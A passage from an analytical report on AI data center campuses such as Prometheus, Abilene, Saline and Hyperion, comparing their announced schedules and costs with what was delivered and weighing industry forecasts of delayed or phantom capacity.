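There is also no company promise to check, because Microsoft declined to tell The Wall Street Journal (2025) how much electricity the site would use. The last building shows how long the final stage can take. In February 2026 it had a finished roof and apparently all of its mechanical equipment, but in mid-May Epoch AI still thought crews were commissioning it. Judging completion by the exterior would have given a date about four months too early.

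Prometheus is a more serious miss. Epoch AI estimates that it had 676 megawatts of IT power at the end of November 2026, assuming that two gas plants started on time. At a facility-to-IT power ratio of 1.4, the whole campus had 0.95 gigawatts and should pass one gigawatt in January 2027, 8 months late, when another building opens. However, Epoch AI uses a ratio of 1.2 for the biggest cloud companies. If that ratio suits Meta better, the campus should pass one gigawatt in July 2027, 14 months late.

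Part of this delay comes from a change in which buildings Epoch AI counts as Prometheus. In April 2026, according to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI removed five older data centers and one tent from the campus after an industry expert explained that they were not the AI buildings it had taken them for. It had credited the older buildings with 129,000 H100 chips, which would need about 170 megawatts at the power use in Newkirk and colleagues' model. Adding that power back would put the campus just over a gigawatt at the end of November, about six months late.

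Meta was roughly half a year late even on the generous count, in large part because of the tents waiting for gas plants. The date for the campus to reach its full size has slipped further. In June 2026 Epoch AI still expected the last buildings to be running that October, but it now expects July 2028, 21 months later.

Mark Zuckerberg made an easier promise, that Prometheus would come online in 2026, according to Data Center Frontier's *Meta's Dual-Track Data Center Strategy*. Its first building was running in October 2025. Data Centre Magazine (2026) gave a harder target of more than a gigawatt by 2026, which Meta has probably missed.

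### Abilene

Crusoe started clearing land at Abilene at the end of May 2024 and began putting up the first two buildings in September. Thousands of people worked on them around the clock. Twelve months later, Crusoe announced that the first phase was live. Cleanview calls this the fastest construction it has measured.

The record may apply to only one of the two buildings. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that a satellite image from September 26, 2025 shows the first building finished, with cars parked neatly outside, while trucks and construction equipment still surrounded the second. It dates the second building's completion to December 24, which would mean construction took 15 months, still a fast pace.

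During its first winter, the campus went offline for days at a time because of problems with power and cooling equipment, according to reporting by The Information that Cleanview cites. The outages don't affect the dates in the table, since a building counts as operational from the day it first opens. But a tenant who loses several days of computing has reason to think the builder opened too early.

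The next two buildings fell behind. Crusoe started them in March 2025 and, according to its building permits, planned to finish in March 2026. They looked complete from above on March 24. On April 17, Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026) reported that four buildings were operating and put the campus at 0.6 gigawatts.

Five days later Oracle posted that Abilene had 200 megawatts operational, which is the IT power of two buildings. The same day, Epoch AI cut its estimate to about 0.3 gigawatts and moved its date for the last two buildings from July to November. The correction was incomplete, because Epoch AI's revised *OpenAI Stargate* gives the lower figure but still describes four of the eight buildings as operational.

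The exact opening dates of buildings three and four are unclear. Epoch AI now estimates May 23, but Cleanview, citing a press release from Crusoe, wrote in June that the two buildings were not online. Oracle said in June that it had delivered 42 percent of the campus, which is less than the 50 percent that four full buildings would provide. The two buildings were probably two or three months behind the dates in the permits, or slightly more.

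Oracle, meanwhile, told investors that it was on time. Fortune (2026) reported in March that the company had delivered more than 400 megawatts to customers in the previous quarter, 90 percent of it on or ahead of schedule. The 90 percent figure covers all of Oracle's sites, and Oracle's schedule could be later than the dates on Crusoe's permits, so both companies could be right about their own deadlines.

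Oracle has kept close to its later schedule for Abilene. In June it expected to deliver another 35 percent within 90 days, for a total of 77 percent, and the rest in the following quarter, according to Converge Digest. On September 10 it announced that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, or 75 percent. However, a forecast made only three months ahead should be accurate. According to early press reports, the site was to reach nearly a gigawatt by mid-2026.

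Nobody has confirmed when the last two buildings will open. Oracle gave no date for them in September, so Epoch AI extrapolated from the progress of an earlier building. In March 2026 the eighth building looked about as the third had in September 2025. Epoch AI's estimate used an April opening date for the third building, seven months after that September, which suggests early November for the eighth. The third building's date has since been revised to May 23, eight months after that September, which would move the eighth to late November.

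The many satellite images of Abilene make it useful for comparing explanations of delay. The on-site power plant looked complete in March 2026, but crews were still fitting out buildings five to eight at the end of July. This suggests that interior work, rather than a lack of power, was holding up those buildings. However, satellite images can't show whether the power plant worked properly, and the winter outages give some reason to doubt it. There is also no sign that crews got faster with practice. The first building took 12 months, while the third and fourth took at least 14, though Crusoe was by then working on several at once.

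OpenAI had also planned to expand the campus from 1.2 to 2.1 gigawatts, but it dropped the plan in March 2026 and sent the extra capacity to other locations. Microsoft then took the adjacent 900-megawatt site. In June, Epoch AI expected Microsoft's part to start operating in September 2027 and reach full size that November. Crusoe still has the same construction to do, with Microsoft as the customer for part of it, but OpenAI's smaller campus is easier to finish in 2026.

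### From cleared land to a gigawatt

In November 2025 Epoch AI estimated that five campuses would take between 1 and 3.6 years to go from the start of construction to one gigawatt. Both figures relied partly on projections, since none of the campuses had reached a gigawatt yet. The 1-year figure was based on xAI's plan for Colossus 2.

The outcomes have moved the range later. Colossus 2 took about 1.3 years, New Carlisle 2.1 and Abilene probably 2.4. Prometheus has been under construction for more than 4.6 years, but that figure is misleading because Meta cleared the first land in April 2022, before it redesigned its data centers for AI. Without Prometheus, the range is narrow, and the times are far shorter than those for dams and nuclear plants.

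The three finished campuses are also the quickest of the group, so their average is a poor guide to the next one. Slower campuses are left out of that average until they are finished, and Microsoft's larger Fairwater campus in Wisconsin may be one of them. Epoch AI dates its first chips to April 2026, only a month later than projected in November, but says full operation has moved from September 2027 to the second quarter of 2028.

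### Shackelford and Milam counties

OpenAI's next two Texas campuses are at an earlier stage, so more can still go wrong. The larger is in Shackelford County, about 20 kilometers from Abilene, where Vantage is constructing ten buildings with 1.4 gigawatts of IT power. Work began in August 2025, and Vantage promised the first building for late 2026. In Milam County, northeast of Austin, SoftBank's subsidiary SB Energy started clearing land in September 2025. According to regulatory filings, the first building there was due to be ready by October 2026.

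In April 2026 the Financial Times reported that the Shackelford and Milam campuses were probably behind schedule, based on satellite analysis by SynMax. Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction* summarizes the findings. At Shackelford, SynMax saw six cleared plots, with signs of development on only one. It thought Vantage might deliver one building by the end of the year but considered 2027 more realistic. At Milam, it saw only one building under construction.

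The companies denied any delay. OpenAI said its construction program was on schedule and would accelerate, and Oracle said each of its data centers for OpenAI was "moving forward on time." SB Energy said Milam was on pace to be one of the fastest data centers of its kind.

SynMax's assessment of Shackelford may have been too pessimistic. Epoch AI saw roofing on the first building in an image from April 14, and its later record adds steel framing on three buildings. Tom's Hardware gave late 2026 as the delivery date for all 1.4 gigawatts, which also made the project look further behind than it was. Vantage gave that date for handing over one building, which the tenant would then have to equip.

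But SynMax seems to have been right about the date. In June, Oracle told investors that deliveries to its customer at Shackelford would begin in the first half of 2027. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford*, updated in July, cites a state filing that gives February 15, 2027 as the completion date for the first building. Epoch AI allows six months after that for commissioning and installation, so it expects the building to start operating in August. A month earlier, it had expected January.

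Oracle's claim to be on time could still be true if its contract with OpenAI didn't require it to deliver anything before 2027. Vantage seems likely to miss its own date by a couple of months. A lack of power is not the obvious cause, because Oracle also reported that 115 megawatts were available more than a month ahead of schedule, before any building was ready to use them.

Milam is harder to judge because its first building was not yet due when Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* listed no capacity online in July, three months before the due date. OpenAI had announced that Milam and a smaller site in Lordstown, Ohio, could together reach 1.5 gigawatts by 2027. Epoch AI expects Milam to be complete at the end of 2028. It notes that campuses have typically taken two to two and a half years to reach a gigawatt, which would put Milam there in about January 2028, but it adds a year because delays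 are more likely than early finishes. To match New Carlisle's pace, SB Energy would need a gigawatt running at Milam by late October 2027.

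## What campuses have cost compared with their first announced price

The stated price of Oracle's campus in Saline Township, Michigan, more than doubled in six months, before any building was finished. Related Digital is developing the site, and OpenAI will use the chips. Tolomia (2026), in *A data center went from a $7 billion price tag*, gives the price as $7 billion at the announcement in 2025 and $16 billion when Related Digital secured financing in April 2026. Neither figure is a final cost, and the two probably don't cover the same things. If the increase is treated as a cost overrun, the ratio is 2.3, slightly worse than the average for nuclear plants in Flyvbjerg's data.

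### Saline Township

At least six figures for the campus have appeared.

| Date | Figure | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Lawsuit settlement, before construction | $4.8 billion | Project value, later used for a local tax break |
| October 2025 | $7 billion | Price in news reports of the announcement |
| December 2025 | $10 billion | Deal that the investment firm Blue Owl declined to fund |
| January 2026 | $14 billion | Debt that banks hoped to raise |
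| April 2026 | $16 billion | Project price at financing |
| July 2026 | $43 billion | Oracle's valuation for property tax |

The July figure of $43 billion probably exceeds April's $16 billion because it includes the chips, rather than because the project became more expensive. Michigan Public's *Saline Township approves smaller-than-planned tax breaks for Open AI data center* (2026) reports that Oracle gave the July figure when seeking a tax break on both real and personal property. That kind of tax break can cover the servers as well as the buildings, according to Howell Township, another Michigan community. The $27 billion difference is close to the $25 billion or so that Epoch AI's standard rate gives for the servers and network of a campus this size.

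Oracle also had a reason to prefer a high valuation. Bridge Michigan put the tax break at $147 million a year on the $43 billion valuation and less than $20 million a year on the settlement's $4.8 billion figure. The township board chose the lower value on July 14. Three days later it followed its lawyers' advice and accepted Oracle's, according to WEMU's *Saline Township reverses course, gives full tax break to Oracle* (2026).

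The $9 billion difference between the October and April figures is harder to explain, and it doesn't seem to come from a bigger campus. The Michigan Governor's Office's *Gov. Whitmer on Stargate Announcement from OpenAI, Oracle, & Related Digital* (2025) listed 2,500 construction jobs, 450 permanent jobs on site and 1,500 more in the county. ENR's *Oracle's $16B Michigan Data Center Secures Financing as Power Contracts Face Appeals* gave the same numbers six months later. The campus was also already a one-gigawatt project in December, when Business Recorder's *Oracle data center plan hit as Blue Owl walks* (2025) called it a $10 billion deal.

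Financing costs explain part of the gap. According to the law firm Paul Hastings (2026), the project's owner sold $14 billion of notes at 7.5 percent, or $87.5 million of interest a month. The credit rating agency KBRA (2026) expects the four buildings to be finished between December 2026 and January 2028. Interest from May 2026 to January 2028 would be about $1.75 billion, though early rent and earnings on unspent cash could cover some of it.

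KBRA also says contingency, money set aside for surprises, makes up about 12.4 percent of the project budget. On $16 billion, that is roughly $2 billion. Inflation matters less, because at 6 percent a year prices would rise about 7 percent between the announcement and the middle of construction, adding $0.5 billion to the original $7 billion.

| Possible part of the increase | Amount |
|---|---|
| Interest during construction | Up to $1.75 billion |
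| Contingency | Up to $2 billion |
| Inflation | About $0.5 billion |
| Unexplained | At least $4.75 billion |

These amounts assume that the $7 billion included no interest, contingency or future inflation. The unexplained part could come from extra scope, a true increase in cost, or other items that the first figure left out.

The most likely explanation is that the October price of $7 billion left out some costs, because it was too low for a campus of this size. KBRA gives the campus's capacity as 974 megawatts, while ENR reports an expected draw of 1,383 megawatts. ENR's figure is 1.42 times KBRA's, so KBRA is probably counting IT power and ENR facility power. At Epoch AI's figure of $12 billion per gigawatt of IT power, construction should cost $11.7 billion. Subtracting estimated interest and contingency from the April price of $16 billion leaves $12.25 billion, which is close to that,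 so the April price looks ordinary.

The timing supports this, because construction problems can't have added $7 billion so soon after work began. Bloomberg's *Blackstone Weighs Bigger Role for Oracle's Michigan Data Center* (2026) reports that Bank of America was already trying to raise $14 billion of debt by January 2026. Construction had begun only in November 2025 according to KBRA, and in the first quarter of 2026 according to ENR.

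If the April financing counts as the investment decision, the right baseline for Saline is about $16 billion, and nobody can calculate the overrun until the last building is finished. That baseline excludes large battery installations, which Oracle is paying for through a separate contract with the local utility that will own them. ENR reports that the batteries let the campus have 12 emergency generators instead of nearly 600. A cost that would normally be in the construction budget is therefore in a power contract, and the public version of that contract is partly redacted.

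Much of this is unclear because Related Digital has not said what the $7 billion covered. Its spokesperson did not answer questions about the gap. The contractor's guaranteed price, the interest included in the $16 billion and Oracle's rent are also undisclosed.

### Hyperion and Van Buren Township

The cost of Meta's Hyperion campus in Richland Parish, Louisiana, has increased even more. Lake (2026), in *Meta's AI data center cost went from $10 billion to $50 billion*, writes that it has quintupled in less than two years. The planned campus has also grown.

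| Date | Price | Planned capacity | Price per gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | $10 billion | Over 2 gigawatts | Under $5 billion |
| October 2025 | $27 billion | 2 gigawatts | $13.5 billion |
| July 2026 | Over $50 billion | 5 gigawatts | Over $10 billion |

The original plan had over 4 million square feet of floor space (Fortune, 2026), and the July plan has nearly 10 million (Louisiana Economic Development, *Meta Commits More Than $50 Billion for North Louisiana Project*). At Meta's first price per gigawatt, the larger campus would cost about $25 billion. Extra size therefore accounts for $15 billion of the $40 billion increase, and a higher price per gigawatt accounts for the other $25 billion.

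Measured from October 2025, the price per gigawatt has instead fallen by about a quarter. Construction costs were rising during those nine months, so the prices almost certainly cover different things. The Next Web's *Meta's Hyperion data centre hit $50bn* reports that the $27 billion price followed a joint venture between Meta and Blue Owl. That price may include financing costs that the others omit. None of the prices can include all the chips, because servers and network equipment for five gigawatts would cost $130 billion at Epoch AI's rate.

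The $50 billion probably excludes the power plants too. Entergy, the local utility, first planned three gas plants at a cost of $3 billion. In March 2026 Meta agreed to pay for seven more, bringing the total to 7.5 gigawatts, according to Fortune. Meta will cover the cost over a 20-year electricity agreement. Dividing $50 billion by five gigawatts would therefore make Hyperion look too cheap compared with a campus that owns its power plant.

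Google's planned campus in Van Buren Township, near Detroit, may be the next to appear to overrun. A local tax approval lists $7.8 billion in real and personal costs, according to the Belleville Area Independent. The township approved the site plan for the one-gigawatt campus in October 2026 (House 2026, *Township vote paves way for Michigan's second hyperscale data center*). A campus of that size, including its chips, should cost nearly five times the amount in the tax approval. The approval presumably covers only a first stage or some of the equipment. If Google later announces a cost of $30 billion or more, the price will seem to have quadrupled even if construction goes as planned.

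### A higher price for an earlier opening

A typical powered shell costs $9 to $11 billion per gigawatt, according to Cleanview. Crusoe's chief executive, Chase Lochmiller, told Stanford students that his company's data centers cost $19.2 billion per gigawatt, including their gas plants. That is more than twice what one of Amazon's data center partners plans to spend per gigawatt on a grid-connected project in Texas.

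The gas plants probably don't explain the whole difference of $8 to $10 billion. Hyperion's ten plants average 0.75 gigawatts each, so the $3 billion for the first three comes to roughly $1.3 billion per gigawatt. Crusoe's smaller turbines may cost more, but even at three times that price they would account for at most half the difference.

Some of the rest may come from the buildings. Tolomia reports that liquid cooling and denser equipment can raise the cost of an AI facility to $20 million or more per megawatt, compared with $10 to $12 million for a standard one. Turner & Townsend estimates that liquid cooling adds 7 to 10 percent, which suggests a much smaller effect. Crusoe also had crews working around the clock. Cleanview quotes an OpenAI engineer who told The Information that Crusoe's "fail and iterate" approach "has definitely not been cheap." Lochmiller's figure may also include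 interior work that a powered shell leaves to the tenant.

The overrun ratio measures how accurate the cost forecast was, so an expensive design doesn't raise it if the owner budgeted for that design. Suppose one owner approves a gas-powered campus at $19.2 billion to avoid a five-year wait for the grid, and spends exactly that. Another approves a grid-connected campus at $10 billion and spends $13 billion. The second campus has an overrun ratio of 1.3 and the first has no overrun, even though the second owner spent $6.2 billion less.

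Crusoe's $19.2 billion could still include an overrun. If its backers approved $15 billion and the rest went on repairs and rushed changes, the ratio of final cost to approved budget would be 1.28. Nobody outside the deal can tell, because Crusoe hasn't published the approved budget.

### Construction inflation in 2025 and 2026

Turner & Townsend's index for conventional air-cooled data centers rose 5.5 percent in 2025. For 2026, the property company JLL forecasts a 6 percent rise in the global average cost, to $11.3 million per megawatt, according to Tolomia. At 6 percent a year, the cost of a campus would take about 14 years to rise from $7 billion to $16 billion.

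Builders' bids have risen faster than the index in many cases. Almost half of the respondents to Turner & Townsend's survey reported increases of 6 to 15 percent over the past year, and another 21 percent reported more than 15 percent. An owner who budgets for a 6 percent increase could easily run short of money.

Other statistics mix inflation with changes in what people are building. ConstructConnect's average cost per square foot rose 80 percent in a year, from $534 to $960. Prices for the same work can't have risen that much if Turner & Townsend's index is even roughly right. AI data centers hold far more power and cooling equipment per square foot.

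Several shortages are pushing prices up. Tolomia cites figures from the consultancy Wood Mackenzie showing that power transformers cost 77 percent more than in 2019, and that supply fell 30 percent short of demand in 2025. Prices may rise another 20 to 30 percent in the coming years. A missing transformer harms a project's schedule much more than its budget. Tolomia puts the extra cost from higher prices at tens of millions of dollars per project, well under 1 percent of Saline's budget.

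Land also gets too much attention for its small share of the budget. At the 2024 average of $244,000 an acre, Saline's 250 acres would cost $61 million. Even at Northern Virginia prices of $2 to $3 million an acre, the site would cost $500 to $750 million, or 3 to 5 percent of the $16 billion.

Labor is harder to quantify but could matter more, since a large campus needs thousands of workers. The American construction industry was short of about 439,000 workers in November 2025, and data center jobs pay up to 30 percent more than other construction work. Bryant (2026), in *The AI giants are facing a severe case of financial indigestion*, reports salaries of $750,000 for top electricians.

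### Who pays when costs rise

Saline has a guaranteed maximum price contract, under which the builder pays any cost above an agreed ceiling unless the owner changes the job. The ceiling protects the owner only as long as the contractor can afford the loss. KBRA estimates that replacing the contractor would cost 7 to 13 percent of the guaranteed price, which the contingency should be about enough to cover. The developer's parent company has also given a limited guarantee during construction.

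The contingency is less generous compared with overruns on past projects. It would run out if the rest of the budget rose by 14 percent. That covers the average overrun in Flyvbjerg's data for wind farms, 12 percent, but not for fossil thermal plants, 18 percent, or buildings, 58 percent. However, KBRA reports that the owner has already ordered the equipment it is buying itself and the final fit-out, which reduces the risk of price increases.

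Oracle has a triple-net lease at Saline, which makes the tenant responsible for taxes, insurance and maintenance. These are costs of running the building, so the lease type alone doesn't make Oracle pay for a construction overrun. Whether Oracle's rent rises with construction costs is not public.

A long enough delay at Saline could leave Oracle owing rent on a building it can't use, because the rent starts on a fixed date and Oracle can't end the lease if the building is late. That date is well after the planned dates of the builder, Related Digital, so the builder can miss its own schedule without missing the date in the lease.

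These terms help developers borrow. Clifford Chance's *The Data Center Lease is the Bond* (2026) argues that a data center bond's rating is in substance a rating of the lease. The law firm worked on the financing of both Hyperion and Saline, so it has an interest in telling developers that careful drafting matters. But investors do seem to care about lease terms. According to Business Recorder's source, Blue Owl walked away from Saline partly because it considered the leases less favorable than those in its other deals with Oracle.

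Other contracts put the risk on the supplier. The London startup Nscale has a $44.6 billion contract to provide computing to Anthropic. Bryant reports that the contract gives Nscale only limited relief for supply-chain delays and may let Anthropic cancel without liability if Nscale misses its delivery dates. Losing the contract would cost Nscale far more than a normal late fee. At Project Jupiter, where costs have also risen, Oracle appears to owe the financiers some payments even if it can defer its rent.

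Whether an overrun appears in the records can also depend on who pays for it. If a builder guarantees a price of $10 billion and spends $11.5 billion, the owner's accounts show a project on budget. The extra $1.5 billion appears as a loss in the builder's accounts, perhaps combined with the results of fifty other jobs.

### Why AI campuses have no overrun rate yet

Nobody can yet calculate a figure comparable with Flyvbjerg's, because no company has published both the approved budget and the final cost of a gigawatt campus in enough detail to confirm that they cover the same work.

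A government building a railway usually has to defend its budget in public, and auditors may examine the final bill. A private owner has little reason to disclose its budget or final cost, because suppliers can use a published budget to judge how much to charge, and lenders worry when an overrun is published. In June 2026, after the financing was finished, Oracle (2026) still called Saline a "multi-billion-dollar" campus.

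Most published prices were disclosed for another purpose, such as a tax application or a bond sale, and the definition of the project varies among them. Dividing the last price by the first would give a high overrun rate, but mostly because companies had started including the cost of chips.

Bond-financed campuses should eventually provide better data, because their lenders have a dated budget and a reason to track spending against it. Saline could be one of the first, in 2028, if its owners or bondholders release the final figures. Until then, the closest available figure is the 6 percent average overrun that Foresight reported for older data centers, though those projects were much smaller.

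### What a month's delay costs at Saline

Interest on Saline's notes is $87.5 million a month whether or not the campus is open. KBRA expects income to average 1.14 times the debt payments, which suggests rent of at least $100 million a month.

Oracle would lose more from a delay than its landlord would. Bontigui and colleagues estimate cloud revenue at $12 to $15 million a year per megawatt of IT power, which comes to $1.0 to $1.2 billion a month for 974 megawatts. A 10 percent overrun on the $16 billion budget would cost $1.6 billion, no more than the revenue lost in a delay of about seven weeks.

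A delay would cost Oracle less if it could wait to buy servers until a few months before opening, as Bryant reports that Amazon typically does. By Epoch AI's figures, the servers and network at Saline would cost about $500 million for each month of their working life. Subtracting that from the lost revenue leaves a loss of roughly $500 to $700 million a month, before savings on electricity. At that rate, a delay of two to three and a half months would cost as much as the 10 percent overrun. If Oracle learns of the delay only after the chips have arrived, the loss is closer to the full revenue.

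By the same rough arithmetic, the extra $8 to $10 billion per gigawatt for Crusoe's design pays for itself if it brings the opening forward by about one to two years. The actual threshold is somewhat lower, because a campus with its own power plant buys less electricity from the grid. Crusoe's campus took no less time to open than New Carlisle, which runs on grid power. But the extra spending would be well worth it in Northern Virginia, where the wait for a grid connection can be seven years.

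## How much announced capacity is built by its promised date

The first gigawatt campuses mostly ran a few months late. Throughout 2026, news outlets repeated a gloomier claim about the industry as a whole, that half of the year's data centers would be delayed or canceled.

It is hard to check how much announced data center capacity is built on time because nobody keeps an official count. Yglesias (2026), in *There’s an awful lot we don’t know about data centers*, describes giving up on an article because he couldn't find out how many data centers Americans had built in 2025. The US government publishes monthly data on power plants but has no equivalent for data centers, and companies treat some of the details as trade secrets. The available figures come mostly from firms that sell research, each with its own list of projects.

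### Sightline's count

The best-known figures come from the energy research company Sightline Climate. *Data center outlook* (Wang, 2026) reports that Sightline was tracking 777 data centers larger than 50 megawatts, totaling 190 gigawatts, all announced since 2024. Developers had planned to open 110 projects in 2025. *Data centers hit by power delays, equipment shortages* (Semafor, 2026) reports that 26 percent of them ran late and another 10 percent quietly changed their target dates. If those groups don't overlap, about 40 of the 110 missed their original date.

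It isn't clear whether the 26 percent is a share of projects or of capacity. Semafor and Latitude Media apply it to projects. Wang's summary and a press release from Sightline Climate apply it to capacity, but apply the 10 percent to projects. Both versions of the 26 percent can be right only if the late projects were about average in size.

Wang counted at least 16 gigawatts due in 2026 across roughly 140 projects. About 5 gigawatts were under construction in February, and the other 11 showed no visible progress. She expected 30 to 50 percent of the capacity to be late. *Data center construction delays grow* (Hiar, 2026) reports her estimate as a share of projects instead.

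TechSpot presented these worldwide figures as American. *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled*, a SemiAnalysis rebuttal by Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros (2026), puts the American part at roughly 12 gigawatts. The worldwide and American totals are both reported with the same 5 gigawatts under construction, so nearly all of that must be in the United States.

Sightline forecast that 30 to 50 percent of the 16 gigawatts due in 2026 would be late, but by its own count, construction hadn't started on 11 of them. Wang gives typical build times of 12 to 18 months, and only ten months of the year remained. If the count was right, about 69 percent of the capacity should have been late. For the forecast to hold, 3 to 6 of the unstarted gigawatts would have to be built and opened in ten months. Either the forecast was too optimistic or Sightline had missed a lot of construction.

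Knuhtsen and colleagues think Sightline missed a lot of construction. They estimate from satellite images that the top two cloud companies alone had more than 5 gigawatts under construction in the United States, excluding projects by outside developers. They suspect that Sightline mainly tracks large, publicly announced projects, which are the most likely to be delayed.

The same estimate later circulated under a second name, after Sightline became Currence in June 2026 (Zou and Taylor, *The IPO boom is back, baby!*). In late July, *Up to 50% of data center capacity slated for 2026 could be* (Patrizio, 2026) attributed to Currence the same figures Sightline had published five months earlier, in February, including the 777 projects and the 5 gigawatts under construction. SoftwareSeni's *Why US AI Data Centre Delays and Cancellations Persist Despite Record Investment* cites both Sightline and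 Currence, as if two firms had reached the same conclusion.

### Half the projects were late, but the total arrived

SynMax's *How Accurate Is Our Data Center Forecasting?* reports a better test, because SynMax fixed the list of projects in advance. The list, saved on September 8, 2025, contained 168 projects, totaling 11 gigawatts, that the data company IIR Energy expected to open by June 30, 2026. Only 5.5 gigawatts opened on time, a poor record for dates that were all less than ten months away.

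Yet about 10 gigawatts opened in all, because projects added to the list after September supplied another 5.3. The September list was therefore nearly right about the industry's total but wrong for half the capacity on it. A company selling transformers could use such a list to estimate total demand, but a tenant couldn't use it to tell whether a particular building would open on time.

A data center that opens within ten months of being added to a public list was probably already under construction when it was added. Public lists therefore omit some real projects, as well as including some that never get built.

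SynMax also compared the promised dates with its own forecasts from satellite images. Twelve projects had dates earlier than SynMax thought physically possible, and all but one, a 30-megawatt facility, slipped, by an average of 282 days. Of the 100 projects with dates earlier than SynMax's median forecast, 66 slipped, and the average shift was 192 days. SynMax sells these forecasts, but the result is believable, since a project that hasn't cleared its land is unlikely to open in six months.

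The investment bank Goldman Sachs reports in *US Data Center Power Demand Projected to Double by 2027* (2026) that, historically, about 72 percent of data centers scheduled to open within the next four quarters did so on time. In May 2026 the bank expected the on-time share to fall to roughly 60 percent of capacity for the coming year and 50 percent over two years.

### How much 2026 will add

With a few weeks of 2026 left, the best figures for the whole year are still forecasts, and those for the United States differ by a factor of two.

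| Forecaster | Month in 2026 | Scheduled for 2026 | Expected to open |
|---|---|---|---|
| SynMax | January | 22.6 GW | At most 18.6 GW |
| SynMax | April | Over 30 GW at first | About 10 GW |
| Goldman Sachs | May | About 21 GW (implied) | 13.7 GW |
| SemiAnalysis | June | Not given | 21 GW |
| SynMax | July | 21 GW | 14–16 GW |

SynMax's April figures show the largest drop. Developers had once said that nearly 600 projects would open in 2026, but only about 200 still looked likely to. That month the Financial Times used SynMax's data to report that about 40 percent of the year's projects were at risk of slipping by more than three months, according to Tom's Hardware. The 40 percent is presumably a share of the projects still scheduled for 2026, after most of those with no chance of opening that year had been removed.

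By July SynMax had raised its 2026 forecast to 14 to 16 gigawatts, from 10 in April. *2026 Won't Deliver 21 GW of Data Centers. It Will Deliver 14–16* describes this as the same forecast the company had made since January, which seems inconsistent with the April figure. SynMax's July forecast was below the 21 gigawatts scheduled because about 2 gigawatts hadn't cleared land and several more would have had to be finished before their median forecast dates.

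Goldman's figure is the sum of 2.2 gigawatts that opened in the first quarter and 11.5 expected in the other three. If the 11.5 is 60 percent of what developers had scheduled, they had scheduled about 19 gigawatts for those three quarters and 21 for the year. So Goldman and SynMax seem to start from the same 21 gigawatts and apply similar discounts.

SemiAnalysis expects the whole 21 gigawatts, and Knuhtsen and colleagues argue that their model had already left out speculative projects. Over six months, they changed their year-end forecast by about 1 percent for North American data centers that cloud companies build themselves, and by less than 5 percent for those that developers lease out. The forecast has been steady, but it could still be wrong. If SynMax is right, it will be roughly 30 to 50 percent too high.

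In September, SynMax's *You Asked for Our Recipe. Here It Is* still estimated less than 21 gigawatts for 2026, but now attributed the shortfall to a lack of advanced packaging, the manufacturing stage that joins processors to memory. Two months earlier, SynMax had blamed projects that were slow to start construction. Its total may be right, but the change makes its explanation less convincing.

Even the amount of capacity added in 2025 is uncertain. Goldman counts 8.5 gigawatts for the United States, and SynMax counts about 11. Sightline counts nearly 6 for the whole world, according to Axios' *Global AI data center boom hits delays*. Sightline's count is probably lower because it leaves out smaller and older projects. By Goldman's figures, additions should grow about 60 percent in 2026 even though many projects will be late.

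### Announcements with little behind them

A developer can announce a data center long before it can build one. Knuhtsen and colleagues say that the process from buying land to delivery can take four years or more, and they give three examples of promises for 2026 that were not credible when they were made.

- Energy Abundance announced a 5-gigawatt campus called Data City, with 300 megawatts to open in 2026. Satellite images show no work on the site.
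- APR Energy announced a 400-megawatt campus in Texas in June 2025, with the first phase due in early 2026. It was still looking for a developer and a tenant.
- Cloudburst planned a 1.2-gigawatt campus in San Marcos, Texas, but promised only 50 megawatts for 2026. Some public estimates listed all 1.2 gigawatts for that year, which makes the shortfall look 24 times as large.

Duplicate requests inflate the totals further. Goldman notes that developers often apply in several regions at once and go ahead only at the best site. By April 2026 the Texas grid operator was assessing more than 410 gigawatts of requests from large users, nearly five times the state's record demand. SemiAnalysis considers 311 gigawatts of those requests to be for phantom data centers. Speculative requests slowed after Texas began requiring proof of control over the site and a study fee of at least $100,000.

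Wood Mackenzie estimated that the American data center pipeline reached 241 gigawatts at the end of 2025, up 159 percent in a year, but that only a third of the projects were under active development (Fortune, 2026).

MEED's *Big Tech struggles to deliver data centre promises* (2026) cites data from the research company GlobalData showing that 90 percent of the 583 projects announced in 2025 had not started construction by June 2026. GlobalData rated only 31 of those unstarted projects as highly likely to start. But a data center takes two to three years to permit, power and build, so many of them would not normally have started yet. The 149 projects announced in 2023 that still had not started are stronger evidence of delays.

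Few of these projects are publicly cancelled. Sightline had recorded only nine cancellations by February, but Wang told Hiar that a delay is often the clearest public sign that a project is dead. In June the company, by then called Currence, estimated that roughly half of announced American capacity would never be built. Many of the projects it lists as "delayed" will therefore probably never open.

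Promises for 2027 look no more reliable. SynMax's *Paper GWs vs. Real Progress* suggests that some companies use 2027 as a placeholder because it is close enough to make them look like AI leaders but far enough away to avoid accountability. Roughly 37 gigawatts are due that year, but land clearing had not begun for about 20 of them by August 4, 2026, according to Business Report's *The US data center boom isn’t dying*. The median project takes about 18 months from the start of land clearing, and less than 17 months remained until the end of 2027. SynMax expects the 2027 total to be in the low twenties of gigawatts.

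### Money and inexperienced developers

A regulatory-data company supplied the Financial Times's October count of at least 47 large American projects delayed, withdrawn or refused. The count is a minimum because the company looked only at large projects. *Backyard Data Centers Can Puncture AI Resistance* (Denning, 2026) reports that Data Center Watch, which follows local opposition, had counted about 75 blocked or delayed projects worth $130 billion in the first quarter alone. That three-month count is higher than the other company's count for more than nine months, so the two firms must define their projects differently.

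*Data center cancellations double* (McLaren, 2026) gives the latest figure, $64 billion of planned investment halted in the third quarter. At Epoch AI's costs per gigawatt, that would be 1.7 gigawatts of capacity if the figure includes chips and 5.3 gigawatts if it covers only construction.

Some of the troubled projects are short of money. 정 reports that shares in CoreWeave fell 23.6 percent in one week in October, and that some bonds traded at distressed prices. SB Energy, which is building OpenAI's campus in Milam County, and the Australian company Firmus Grid postponed or shelved plans to sell shares to the public. Nscale may lose its contract with Anthropic if it can't raise the money for a data center in West Virginia.

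A developer short of money can end up short of equipment, because manufacturers of the main electrical equipment are booked three to four years ahead and buyers pay in advance to hold a place in the queue. For on-site power systems, Knuhtsen and colleagues have heard of prepayments of 10 to 15 percent. On a $1 billion power plant, that is $100 to $150 million before construction starts. Large cloud companies can pay this easily, but a new developer may have to wait for a lender, who may want to see the equipment order first.

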